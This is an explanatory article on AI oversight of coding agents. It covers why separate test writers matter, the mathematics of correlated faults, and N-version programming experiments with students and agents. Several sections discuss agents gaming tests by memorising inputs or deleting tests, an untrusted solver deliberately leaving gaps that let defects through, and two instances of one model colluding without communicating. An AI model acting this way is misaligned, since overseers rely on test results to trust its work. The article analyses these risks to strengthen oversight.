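# Separating who writes a solution from who writes its tests in AI oversight

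## What it means to separate the solver from the test writer

Separating the solver from the test writer means having one model, the solver, write a solution and a different model or a person, the test writer, write the tests for it. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, can now do both jobs, producing a program from a description and then the tests for that program. The separation matters for AI oversight because people who supervise coding agents cannot read all the code and rely on test results instead. When one agent writes both the code and the tests, a pass shows little more than that the two agree.

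### A payment that goes through twice

A payment service might be required never to charge a customer twice when a payment is retried. Suppose an online shop asks the service to charge a card 40 euros. The service charges the card, but the connection drops before the reply reaches the shop, so the shop sees only a timeout. *Advanced error handling*, a guide for programmers from the payment company Stripe, warns that after such a failure the shop may not know whether the request went through. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to the request. If the shop repeats the request with the same key, the service recognises it and does not charge the card again.

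Suppose the solver builds this mechanism but makes the service store the key only after sending the reply. This works when the connection is good. If the connection drops, sending the reply fails and the service never stores the key. It then treats the retry as a new payment and charges the customer twice, for a total of 80 euros. The solver didn't account for timeouts in the code, and it doesn't account for them in the tests either. Its tests send a payment, wait for the reply, repeat the request with the same key and check that there is only one charge. They pass because the connection never drops during testing.

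Sion and April (2026) use the same failure in *Who Verifies the Builder?* to illustrate what an independent check should report: a payment request, a timeout, a retry and two stored transactions.

### What a pass shows

A test has two parts, an input and an oracle, which defines the correct output. Sion and April write a test suite as a finite set of pairs (*x*, *o*), where *x* is an input or a sequence of interactions and *o* is its oracle. In the solver's suite, *x* was "pay, wait for the reply, repeat" and *o* was "exactly one charge". The missing test has the same oracle, but its input is "pay, cut the connection before the reply, repeat". A test can also have the right input but a weak oracle. If it checked only that the retry receives a success message, it would miss the double charge.

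A program passes the suite when its behaviour satisfies *o* for every *x* in the set. Passing doesn't show how the program behaves on any other input. The payment service can receive endless different sequences of requests and a suite samples only a handful, so far more programs pass the suite than meet the specification (the written statement of what the program must do). *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to repair code and another to write tests, and notes that a pass establishes that the repair satisfies the test's assertions, not that it resolves the task.

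### Four ways in which self-written tests fail

The solver may work to pass the tests instead of doing the task. Many agents write code, run the tests and revise in a loop until everything passes. Sion and April point out that passing then acts as a reward, and nothing in the loop distinguishes a program that meets the specification from one that merely passes. For example, if every payment test used the same key, a program that treated that key as a special case would end the loop. Sion and April cite reports of agents that memorised test inputs, deleted tests or changed the meaning of an operator. They measure the damage as an evaluation gap, the share of programs that pass the visible tests minus the share that pass hidden tests drawn from the same specification. The solver can neither read nor run the hidden tests while it works. If 90 of 100 programs pass the visible tests and 70 pass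 the hidden ones, the gap is 20 points.

Code and tests can also share one misreading, as in the payment case, where a single oversight affected both. Tao and colleagues describe a bug that appears only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that misses this condition repairs and tests only the ordinary case, then concludes that it has finished. Asking the same run for more tests does not necessarily help, because the same oversight can affect those too. In their example from Django, a widely used web framework, a patch checked the type of an argument only when the argument was non-empty, so an empty list went unchecked. A test from a separate agent exposed the bug. But a separate test writer can still make the same mistake as the solver. When this happens without any intent or coordination, the two have a shared blind spot.

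Code can be correct even when its tests miss important cases. Suppose the solver had correctly stored the key together with the charge but never tested a timeout. The code would work at release. If another agent reordered the steps months later and caused the double charge, every test would still pass. Sion and April call this "incomplete self-evidence", and it is the only one of these failures that occurred in their experiment.

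Sion and April stop there, but a solver may also leave a gap on purpose. For example, it might find that a retry after a timeout charges twice, then omit the test for this or write one with a weak oracle. It might do this to get an unfinished job accepted, or because it is working against its overseers. An untrusted model is one that overseers must assume might work against them.

Misreadings and thin tests can both occur without intent. Working to the tests involves aiming for a pass, but not a wish to deceive anyone, and a loop or training process that rewards passes can be enough to produce it. Only a deliberate gap requires the solver to know of the defect and choose tests that let it pass. A self-serving gap is a missing or weak test that lets through a defect in the test author's own work or an ally's. The resulting files may look identical in all these cases. A reader of the payment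 tests could not tell whether the author forgot the timeout case or left it out on purpose.

The distinction matters most when interpreting statistics. If a test suite catches 95 of 100 ordinary defects, 95% is a reasonable estimate of its chance of catching the next ordinary defect. But that figure poorly predicts how the suite will do against a solver that knows which five defects get through, because the solver can choose one of that kind. Nearly all the available measurements concern honest mistakes in software, so applying them to deliberate gaps relies on argument rather than direct measurement.

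### Who else could write the tests

Engineers of critical software adopted separate checkers long before coding agents existed. The verification standard IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2017) distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Under NASA's *SWE-141*, a rule for the agency's own projects, this means that the checkers take no part in development, answer to a separate chain of command and have a budget that the developers do not control. DO-178C, the main standard for approving aircraft software, requires more independence for software whose failure would be more dangerous. For software at Level B, where a failure would be hazardous, *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) lists additional points that developers must show "with independence", including that the source code complies with its detailed requirements.

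With AI systems there are more candidates for the checker's job than there were in aviation.

| Who writes the tests | What changes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The same author | Nothing; this is the baseline | Every failure described above |
| A fresh instance of the same model | The test writer has not seen the solver's conversation, reasoning or code | Habits of reading that come from the same training |
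| Another model | The training differs | Mistakes common to many models; possibly less skill |
| A weaker trusted model | Overseers have grounds to think that it is not working against them | Missed faults and wrong expectations, for lack of ability |
| A person | Knowledge that does not come from a model | Human misreadings; slow and expensive work |
| Rotating authors, who take turns | No single author controls all the tests | Gaps that every author in the rotation would leave |

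Sion and April stress that a second agent reduces the shared error only if it does not inherit the solver's interpretation, as it might by reading the solver's code or rationale. Even a fresh instance shares training data with the solver, and experiments are needed to measure how much of the correlation remains.

If an untrusted solver would leave a gap on purpose, a fresh instance of the same model writing the tests might also leave that gap, even if the two never communicate. This is the reason to use a trusted model, one judged unlikely to work against its overseers. But models are usually judged trustworthy because they are less capable, and a less capable model may write worse tests.

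A person does not have to write every line of test code either. Sion and April propose a "Verification Contract", a list of claims that the software must demonstrate before release. A person approves the list before any code exists, and a model turns the claims into tests. The list grows with the number of requirements and risks rather than the amount of code, so the person's task stays manageable.

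### Authorship, timing and access

People who call tests "independent" may be referring to who writes the tests, when that author writes them, or who is allowed to see or change them. Each of these can vary without the others.

In a test-first workflow, the author writes and finalizes the tests before the solution exists. If the solver writes them, it can't fit them to its finished code, but any misreading of the task still affects both the tests and the solution. If another model writes the tests after reading the finished program, the program can still shape what that model expects. For example, if the payment service stores the key after the reply, the test writer may assume that order is intended. Separation is also worth very little if another model writes good tests in advance but the solver can edit the test file.

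Sion and April have a single verifier write tests both before and after it sees the code. It first writes tests from the specification and the program's public interface. It then reads the program and adds tests aimed at that code, but it cannot change the earlier ones.

A solver that can read the tests can tailor its program to them, one that can only run them can still learn from repeated results, and one that can edit them can weaken them. In Sion and April's framework, the solver receives the input, the observed behaviour and the violated requirement for each failure, but never the test code or a suggested repair. Tao and colleagues first check that a new test fails on the unrepaired program. The software that runs the tests then keeps that test fixed, and the solver sees the result and the output after each attempt. Neither design keeps the tests fully hidden, because the solver receives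 results while it works.

Tao and colleagues define independence by the context in which the test writer works and by who has permission to change what. They do not claim that the two agents' errors are statistically independent, and note that the agents can still share a mistaken interpretation.

### How to measure a check

Suppose a test suite checks 100 versions of the payment service, of which 20 are defective and 80 are correct. It rejects 15 of the defective versions and 4 of the correct ones. Its catch rate, the share of defective solutions it rejects, is 75 percent. Its over-rejection, the share of correct solutions it rejects, is 5 percent. Neither figure means much alone, because a suite that rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100 percent.

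The usual statistical labels are confusing here because papers apply them in opposite ways. For Tao and colleagues, a "positive" is a correct repair, so their true-negative rate is the catch rate and their true-positive rate is 100 percent minus the over-rejection rate. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reverses the labels, so a false positive is a rejection of correct code and a false negative is a missed bug.

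A false oracle is a test that rejects correct behaviour because its expected output is wrong or goes beyond the specification. For example, Stripe keeps idempotency keys for at least 24 hours and may then remove them, after which a request with the old key can trigger a new operation. A test that retries after two days and requires a single charge would reject a service that follows this rule. The false-oracle rate counts tests, whereas over-rejection counts solutions, and the two can differ greatly because one false oracle can be enough to block every correct solution. If each of 50 tests independently has a 2 percent chance of being a false oracle, the chance that the suite contains at least one is about 64 percent.

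It is not always clear that the test is at fault. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that write test suites from specifications, includes rules for sorting such failures. Anyone who blames the test must quote the sentence in the specification that shows the test's expectation does not follow. If no sentence addresses the behaviour, the fault is generally attributed to the specification. Sion and April use a simpler criterion, counting every test that fails on a correct reference program as a false oracle, so the two studies' false-oracle rates are not directly comparable. They also exclude these tests when counting detected faults, because a suite could otherwise appear better at finding faults by rejecting correct behaviour.

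*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* attributes both missed bugs and rejections of correct code to the test writer having to guess when the task description leaves an edge case open. In the study, listing the rules and writing one test per rule caught more bugs without failing correct code. The study deliberately used a strong test writer, and a weaker one might choose poor inputs or expect wrong values even when given the rules.

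Catch rate and over-rejection measure how well the tests check a solution. Resolve rate measures the final result, as the share of benchmark tasks whose final solution passes the official tests. For repairs to existing software, the official tests include some that failed before the repair and must now pass, and others that passed before and must still pass. Resolve rate depends on the solver as well as the test writer, and it can fall when bad tests lead a solver to change code that was already correct. Mutation score measures how well a test suite detects small artificial changes to a program.

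Every comparison should report the computation and elapsed time used, along with any hours people spent writing or reviewing tests. A second author usually means more of these resources, and some of the benefit may come from the increase. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their system's improvement includes the effect of additional computation for writing tests and revising repairs, and that they did not compare it with a single agent given the same amount.

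## What probability says about a second author

A second author helps only if it notices what the solver gets wrong. Software engineers worked out most of the mathematics in the 1980s for systems in which several programs back each other up, and it applies to a solver and a test writer with little change.

### The chance that a fault ships

Suppose a specification has many requirements, and the solver can get each of them wrong in one way. For each fault, let *a* be the chance that the solver introduces it and *m* the chance that the tests miss it if it is there. In the payment service, *a* is probably high for the rule that a retry after a timeout must not charge twice, because solvers forget about timeouts. It is probably low for the rule that amounts must be positive.

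A fault ships undetected if the solver commits it and the tests miss it. If the two authors have no contact, these events are independent for any one fault, so the chance of both is *a* × *m*. Averaged over all the possible faults, the risk is E[*am*], where E means "the average of". It is tempting to multiply the two averages instead, but that gives the right answer only if *a* and *m* are uncorrelated across faults. The difference is the covariance:

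Cov(*a*, *m*) = E[(*a* − E[*a*])(*m* − E[*m*])] = E[*am*] − E[*a*]E[*m*]

Rearranging gives the risk:

E[*am*] = E[*a*]E[*m*] + Cov(*a*, *m*)

The covariance is positive when the tests tend to miss the faults that the solver tends to commit, and negative when the tests are best at catching those faults.

Suppose a program has 90 easy requirements and 10 hard ones. On an easy requirement, the solver errs with probability 0.02 and the tests miss the error with probability 0.1. On a hard one, these probabilities are 0.42 and 0.9. The solver's average error probability *a* is 0.06 and the tests' average miss probability *m* is 0.18. If the two were independent, the risk per requirement would be 0.06 × 0.18 = 0.0108, or about one shipped fault per program. The true risk is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.42 × 0.9 = 0.0396, or about four shipped faults per program. This is about 3.7 times as high, and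 the difference of 0.0288 is the covariance between the two probabilities.

The solver in this example commits six faults per program on average, and the tests miss 3.96 of them, or 66 percent. The same tests would miss only 18 percent of faults planted one in every requirement. A catch rate therefore depends on whose faults are used to measure it. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) allow for this in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. To estimate how many faults remain in a program after a check, they weight the chance of missing each fault by the chance that the program contains it.

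### What working apart achieves

The idea behind the extra term goes back to Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), which studied N-version programming, where several teams write programs to the same specification and a majority vote decides the output. Supporters hoped that programs from separate teams would fail independently. Two programs that each failed once in a thousand uses would then fail together only once in a million.

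Eckhardt and Lee define a function θ(*x*), the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If two teams work without contact, both programs fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs gives:

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance of a quantity is its covariance with itself, so this is the earlier formula with the same θ in place of both *a* and *m*. A variance is never negative, so separate teams can't do better than independence on average. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the teams match it only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

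*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five inputs. One input makes up 99 percent of use, and every program handles it correctly. The other four are rare, and the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on them ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A single program fails on 0.58 percent of uses. Two programs from separate teams fail together on 0.37 percent, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. The rate is this high because if one program has failed, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program has probably failed too.

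A fresh instance of the same model is at best in the position of Eckhardt and Lee's second team. It has not seen the solver's reasoning, so the solver's slip on a requirement does not itself cause a gap in the tests. But the requirement is just as hard for both. If the solver wrote the tests itself and carried every misreading of a hard requirement into them, the tests would miss all of its faults on those requirements instead of 90 percent. That would raise *m* from 0.9 to 1 and the risk from 0.0396 to 0.0438. With these numbers, separating the authors removes only about a tenth of the risk. If the fresh instance missed only half of the faults on hard requirements, the risk would fall to 0.0228.

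The formula also fails when the two authors have contact. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that most models of this kind make very restrictive assumptions and fit only versions that teams develop in rigorous isolation. A test writer that reads the solver's code is not isolated, so *m* has to mean the chance that it misses a fault given that the solver has committed the fault and the test writer has read the code. This chance can be lower than it would be without contact, because reading the code may reveal the fault, or higher, because the code may pass on the solver's misreading.

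Writing programs in isolation has not been enough to make them fail independently. Knight and Leveson found this in 1986 with 27 programs written by people, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found the same in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* with 48 programs written by coding agents. The agents' programs failed together on 429 test cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

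### Methods that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's result is pessimistic because both teams draw on the same population of programmers and find the same things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use different methods, such as different languages or testing practices. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail becomes:

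E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

This covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. If what one team finds hard is easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same is possible for tests. Suppose another test writer also has an average *m* of 0.18, but misses 19 percent of the faults in easy requirements and only 9 percent of those in hard ones. The risk drops from 0.0396 to 0.0072, below the 0.0108 for independence, because this writer's tests miss fewer faults in the hard requirements, where the solver makes them more often.

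Some evidence suggests that different ways of checking have different blind spots. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied their model to an experiment on two simulated railway-signalling programs with eight planted faults each. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by running tests. The readers missed one fault 78 percent of the time and the testers missed it 19 percent. The readers missed another fault 15 percent of the time and the testers missed it 94 percent.

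In one program the covariance was −0.038. A reader and a tester together would leave 17.9 percent of its faults undetected, compared with 21.7 percent under independence, 25.3 percent for two readers and 32.9 percent for two testers. In the other program the covariance was 0.004, and the mixed pair would leave slightly more faults undetected than under independence, but still fewer than two readers or two testers. The sign of the covariance differed even though the programs were of the same kind and were checked in the same two ways. Both methods were checks on finished code, so these figures don't measure the covariance between a solver and a test writer.

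In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system, and they conclude that developers have to measure the dependence. They also warn that a very different method may be so much worse on average that using the better method twice would be safer. This is a problem for anyone who wants a weaker model to write the tests. In the example, a weaker test writer that missed half of all faults, easy and hard alike, would leave a risk of 0.03. That is still lower than the risk left by the test writer that shares the solver's blind spots, even though the weaker writer's average miss rate is nearly three times as high. If the weaker writer missed more than 66 percent of faults, it would leave the higher risk.

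### When the solver chooses its fault

So far, we have assumed that the solver makes mistakes by accident. An untrusted solver trying to get a defect past the tests can choose which defect to introduce, and then the average of *m* no longer matters.

If the solver cannot see the tests, it does best to put the defect where it expects *m* to be highest. In the example, that is any of the hard requirements, where the defect gets through with probability 0.9. The solver has to guess which requirements are hard, and it is well placed to do so if it is the same model as the test writer.

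A solver that can read the tests doesn't have to guess where the gaps are, and it needs only one. With only 90 easy requirements, each with an independent 0.1 probability of a gap in its tests, the chance that there is no gap is 0.9⁹⁰, or less than one in ten thousand. Even with a much better suite, where each of 100 requirements has only a 1 percent chance of a gap, the solver still finds at least one gap 63 percent of the time. Without access to the tests, its chance of getting a defect past them is 1 percent.

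In general, let *M* be 1 for a requirement if the finished suite has a gap there and 0 otherwise, so that *m* is the average of *M* over the suites that the test writer might produce. A solver that cannot see the tests succeeds with probability max E[*M*], the highest average for any single requirement. A solver that can see them succeeds with probability E[max *M*], the chance that a gap exists anywhere, which is never smaller than max E[*M*]. The 63 percent figure assumes that any defect would serve the solver's purpose. If only five of the 100 requirements were worth breaking, it would fall to about 5 percent.

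Hiding the tests also makes repeated attempts risky. A solver with a 90 percent chance of going uncaught on each attempt has only about a 35 percent chance of going uncaught through ten, so overseers who investigate every serious failure would probably notice it. A solver that reads the tests can wait until it sees a gap and so avoid ever being caught.

This is the reason both to finalize the tests before the solution exists and to hide them from the solver. Finalizing them first keeps information about the solution from the test writer, who then can't leave a gap around an existing defect, whether by accident or on purpose. Hiding them keeps information about the tests from the solver.

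Writing the tests first and hiding them from the solver both have drawbacks. Tests written before the code cannot target its peculiarities, although the test writer can add more later, as Sion and April's verifier does. Extra tests can close gaps without opening new ones, but they may add false oracles. Hiding the tests makes it harder for an honest solver to fix its mistakes.

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) defend using probability to model deliberate attacks. They argue that it applies because the attacker is uncertain about the system and the owner is uncertain about the attacker. This was a reply to critics who had argued that an attacker knows what it is doing, so there is nothing random to model. Hiding the tests keeps the solver uncertain in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini also discuss the objection that an attacker who can defeat one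 defence can easily defeat two copies of it. They recommend making each layer of defence especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others, which counts against asking the same model for a second test suite. Choosing the test writer at random would add to the solver's uncertainty, because the solver would have to aim for a gap that most of the candidates share.

The table compares four test writers for the program with 100 requirements. The last column is for a solver that chooses its fault and knows the test writer's habits but cannot see the tests.

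| Test writer | *m*, easy | *m*, hard | Average *m* | Faults shipped per program by an honest solver | Chance that a chosen fault gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the solver's blind spots | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| Equally good everywhere | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 0.18 |
| Better on hard requirements | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Weaker, but with no blind spots | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

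Concentrating the tests where the solver tends to go wrong is useful if the solver is honest, but if it chooses its fault, it is more useful to lower the highest *m*, wherever that is. A weaker test writer might do this better than a strong one with a few large blind spots, but the last row assumes that the weaker one has none. A real weak model may well have even more trouble with the hard requirements than the strong one does.

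### Two untrusted instances of one model

These calculations assume that the test writer is trying to catch the fault. That assumption may be false if the solver and the test writer are instances of the same untrusted model, even if overseers block all communication between them.

People sometimes cooperate without communicating. Two friends who lose each other in an unfamiliar town may both go to the main square, because each expects the other to go there. This works when both want the same outcome and can predict what the other will do. Two instances of one model may be unusually good at it. They come from the same training, so if one has an aim that leads it to plant a defect, the other may well have it too. Each can also predict the other by considering what it would do in the same position. The test writer could cooperate without knowing that there was a defect, as long as it expected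 that the solver might be an instance like itself and might benefit from weak tests.

In that case, *m* could approach 1 for the chosen fault, even if it was very low for honest mistakes. A good record on ordinary faults would offer little reassurance, because the test writer could work honestly whenever nothing was at stake.

Such cooperation is far from certain. The test writer might care only about the outcome of its own run, and so gain nothing from the solver's success. It might also fail to guess which gap in the tests would help the solver, and making the whole suite weak would be conspicuous. Using an untrusted model from a different developer should make cooperation harder, since the two models have less in common, but it cannot rule it out. We can't estimate how likely cooperation is from statistics about honest mistakes. A cautious overseer could assume the worst and set *m* to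 1 for two untrusted instances of the same model. Then even a fairly weak trusted model would be a better test writer than a second untrusted instance.

### The cost in correct work

A check also rejects some correct work. Suppose a solver produces 70 correct solutions and 30 defective ones, and the check rejects 80 percent of the defective solutions and 10 percent of the correct ones. It accepts 6 defective solutions and 63 correct ones. Defective solutions fall from 30 percent of those produced to just under 9 percent of those accepted, but the check rejects 7 correct solutions.

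The check stops 24 defective solutions and loses 7 correct ones. Leaving aside the cost of running it, this is a good trade if the harm from one shipped defect exceeds about 0.3 times the value of a correct solution. Most software easily meets that condition. But over-rejection matters more as solvers improve. If 97 of the solver's 100 solutions are correct, the same check stops 2.4 defective solutions on average and loses 9.7 correct ones, so the harm from a defect must exceed four times the value of a correct solution for the check to be worthwhile.

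A person could recover the 7 correct solutions by reviewing the 31 rejected ones, which is less work than reviewing all 100. Sending the rejected solutions back to the solver takes even less work, but the solver may then break correct code to pass a test with the wrong expected output.

The benefit can disappear if the faults are deliberate. Suppose the solver aims the faults in all 30 defective solutions at the weakest part of the tests, and the catch rate falls to 0.1. The check now passes 63 correct solutions and 27 defective ones. Of the accepted solutions, 30 percent are defective, the same as with no check, because the check rejects correct and defective solutions at the same rate.

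### Should a capable agent check itself?

In a dispute on an AI-safety forum, one participant argued that splitting the roles misses the point of having a capable agent. On this view, an autonomous agent has to monitor and evaluate itself, as a good employee does, without someone else vetting each piece of work. If a model might subtly misspecify its unit tests, and a person has to check them all carefully to find out, automating the work has saved very little effort. The same would apply to a literature review or most other complex intellectual work.

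The other participant replied that the most effective human organisations do split roles. Developers and testers should be different people, and salespeople should not write the database queries that determine whether they earned their bonuses. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a strong version of this split at Centaur, a hardware company that hired dedicated test engineers and gave them a career path equal to that of developers.

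For coding agents, the forum participant proposed never letting one instance change both the code and its tests in the same task. One task might be to write a test that reproduces a bug, and another to make that test pass. A more trusted, less capable model could then review the tests. The aim is to make subtly wrong tests harder to write without making correct ones equally harder. A model that can barely do the job would have no ability to spare for a hidden second goal. The participant acknowledged that they used some of these practices mainly to guard against ordinary mistakes, and that the argument about spare ability fails if the model is hiding how capable it is.

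The two sides are partly discussing different terms in the formula. An agent that checks its own work lowers *a* by repairing some of its faults before anyone else sees them. But it tends to keep the faults it can't recognise, which a test writer with the same blind spots will also miss. Splitting the roles can reduce that overlap, and overseers can combine it with self-checking. The objection about overhead is strong if a person has to check every test, but much weaker if another model writes the tests and the main losses are extra computation and some rejected correct work. Self-checking offers no protection against a deliberate gap left by an untrusted solver, because the solver decides what its own tests will miss.

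## Experiments on whether independent authors make the same mistakes

In the 1980s, software engineers measured how often students who wrote programs separately made the same mistakes. Researchers have now repeated the measurement with language models.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program, each working alone. The program was a simplified part of an anti-missile system. It received up to 100 points representing radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor by evaluating 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. An earlier project had used the same problem, and Knight and Leveson rewrote its specification to remove known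 ambiguities.

The students received 15 sample inputs with correct answers for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

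Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. They actually failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared failures involved programs from both universities.

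Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which holds in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision their programs used. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics, not on the specification.

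They also suggested that shared faults were so common because compilers and ordinary testing may remove most one-off slips, leaving mainly the faults that many people make. They offered this only as a hypothesis, but if it is right, a catch rate measured on all faults will overstate how well the same tests catch shared ones.

### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the experiment.

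The critics called the programming process casual and the programs poor. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on average 0.07 percent of the time, less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The critics also said that 200 tests were too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own work, that the 200 tests were only meant to confirm that each program was fit for the experiment, and that more tests might have removed the faults they were studying.

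The critics also complained that a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. Their own specification ran to 64 pages, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that much of it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which leaves programmers less freedom. The critics also objected to the use of students, though they had used students themselves. The faults of one participant with more than ten years of professional experience coincided with those of a student who had none.

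The critics also cited their own experiment, in which only one pair among 82 faults was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they fail independently.

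The reply is convincing on most points, but the experiment still covered only one small problem. The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and Knight and Leveson had themselves written that the result might not extend to other applications.

### Whether several versions still help

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of using several versions but don't eliminate it. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions and a majority vote would serve better than one excellent version built with the same effort, and that the advantage would grow as the required reliability rose. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this against the 1986 data. A single program failed on average 698 times in a million, and a majority vote of three failed 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual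 rates, the improvement would have been about 640-fold.

The data gave less support to the second half of Hatton's argument. In the 1986 data, the improvement tended to grow, though unevenly, when Littlewood and colleagues removed the least reliable programs. The NASA programs showed the opposite tendency. In simulated conditions where single programs failed 6,387 times in a million, voting reduced failures 64-fold, but where they failed 38 times in a million, it halved them. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that several versions are not always the better investment.

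### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues kept the 1986 specification, the 15 examples, the 200 acceptance tests and the million random inputs, and replaced the students with coding agents. They paired five agent tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, with various models to make 23 combinations. Each combination wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, 5 crashed and 4 gave a wrong answer in the acceptance tests. Of the remaining 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs.

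The agents' programs failed together about 3.7 times as often as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students' programs. This comparison makes the agents look better than they should, because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps with that program alone account for roughly three quarters of the predicted joint failures. Within each language, Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures, where independence predicts 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Shape of Code reports somewhat different figures for each language but also finds far more joint failures than independence predicts.

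Most of the overlap came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. If the points form an obtuse triangle, the circumcircle is larger than necessary, and the program can report that the points don't fit when they do. This mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a geometry error, which clearer wording might not have prevented.

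Majority voting reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. But the one very poor program contributes more than half of the 387, and without it the single-program mean would be about 173. The other two programs can outvote one that is wrong alone, but voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share. About 68 percent of the groups never failed, and those that did failed on 416 inputs on average, almost exactly the number of joint failures within each language.

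### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

An overseer who wants a second author that makes different mistakes could change the model, the programming language or the instructions. In Ron and colleagues' data, changing the agent or the language made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 percent of those from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of those from different agents. The share was 63 percent for pairs in the same language and 55 percent for pairs in different languages.

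Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) separated these factors on a much larger scale in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems to solve in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. Each prompt either gave a plain instruction, asked for step-by-step reasoning or asked for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt style. They discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on 10 ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

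If two programs fail 6 and 5 of 30 tests and their failures are unrelated, they should share one failed test on average, since 6 × 5 / 30 = 1. The actual overlap averaged two standard deviations above this kind of prediction on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases. Part of that increase is an artefact, because the measure grows with the number of tests and there were twice as many edge cases as ordinary inputs. Some of the overlap also arises because some tests are harder than others, but for oversight it is reasonable to count that overlap.

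Nogueira and colleagues measured the practical effect of shared mistakes by calculating the share of the possible gain from majority voting that is actually achieved, where the possible gain assumes that programs fail independently. For example, single programs might solve 80 percent of problems, and a vote might solve 84 percent when it would have solved 90 percent under independence. The vote then achieves 4 of the possible 10 percentage points, a share of 0.4.

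| What the three programs have in common or vary | Share of gain, all the same | Share of gain, at least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model clearly matters most, and changing the prompt hardly matters. Groups of five show the same pattern, and a group from a single model does slightly worse, at 0.24. Nogueira and colleagues don't report results for models from different providers separately, so the 0.44 figure also covers groups that mix models from one company. Results also depend heavily on which models are paired, and the least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59.

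Even so, the absolute gains were small. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five, and no combination beat GPT-OSS alone, which reached 0.98. Voting also failed to beat the best single model in a test outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84 percent and the best single model scored 90.5 percent, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98 percent of the questions.

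Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, yet most had the same underlying fault. They calculated the answer from overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when it depended on how the values were arranged in the grid. Programs that fail on different inputs can therefore share a misconception, and comparing their failed tests would miss it.

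### Whether better models share more mistakes

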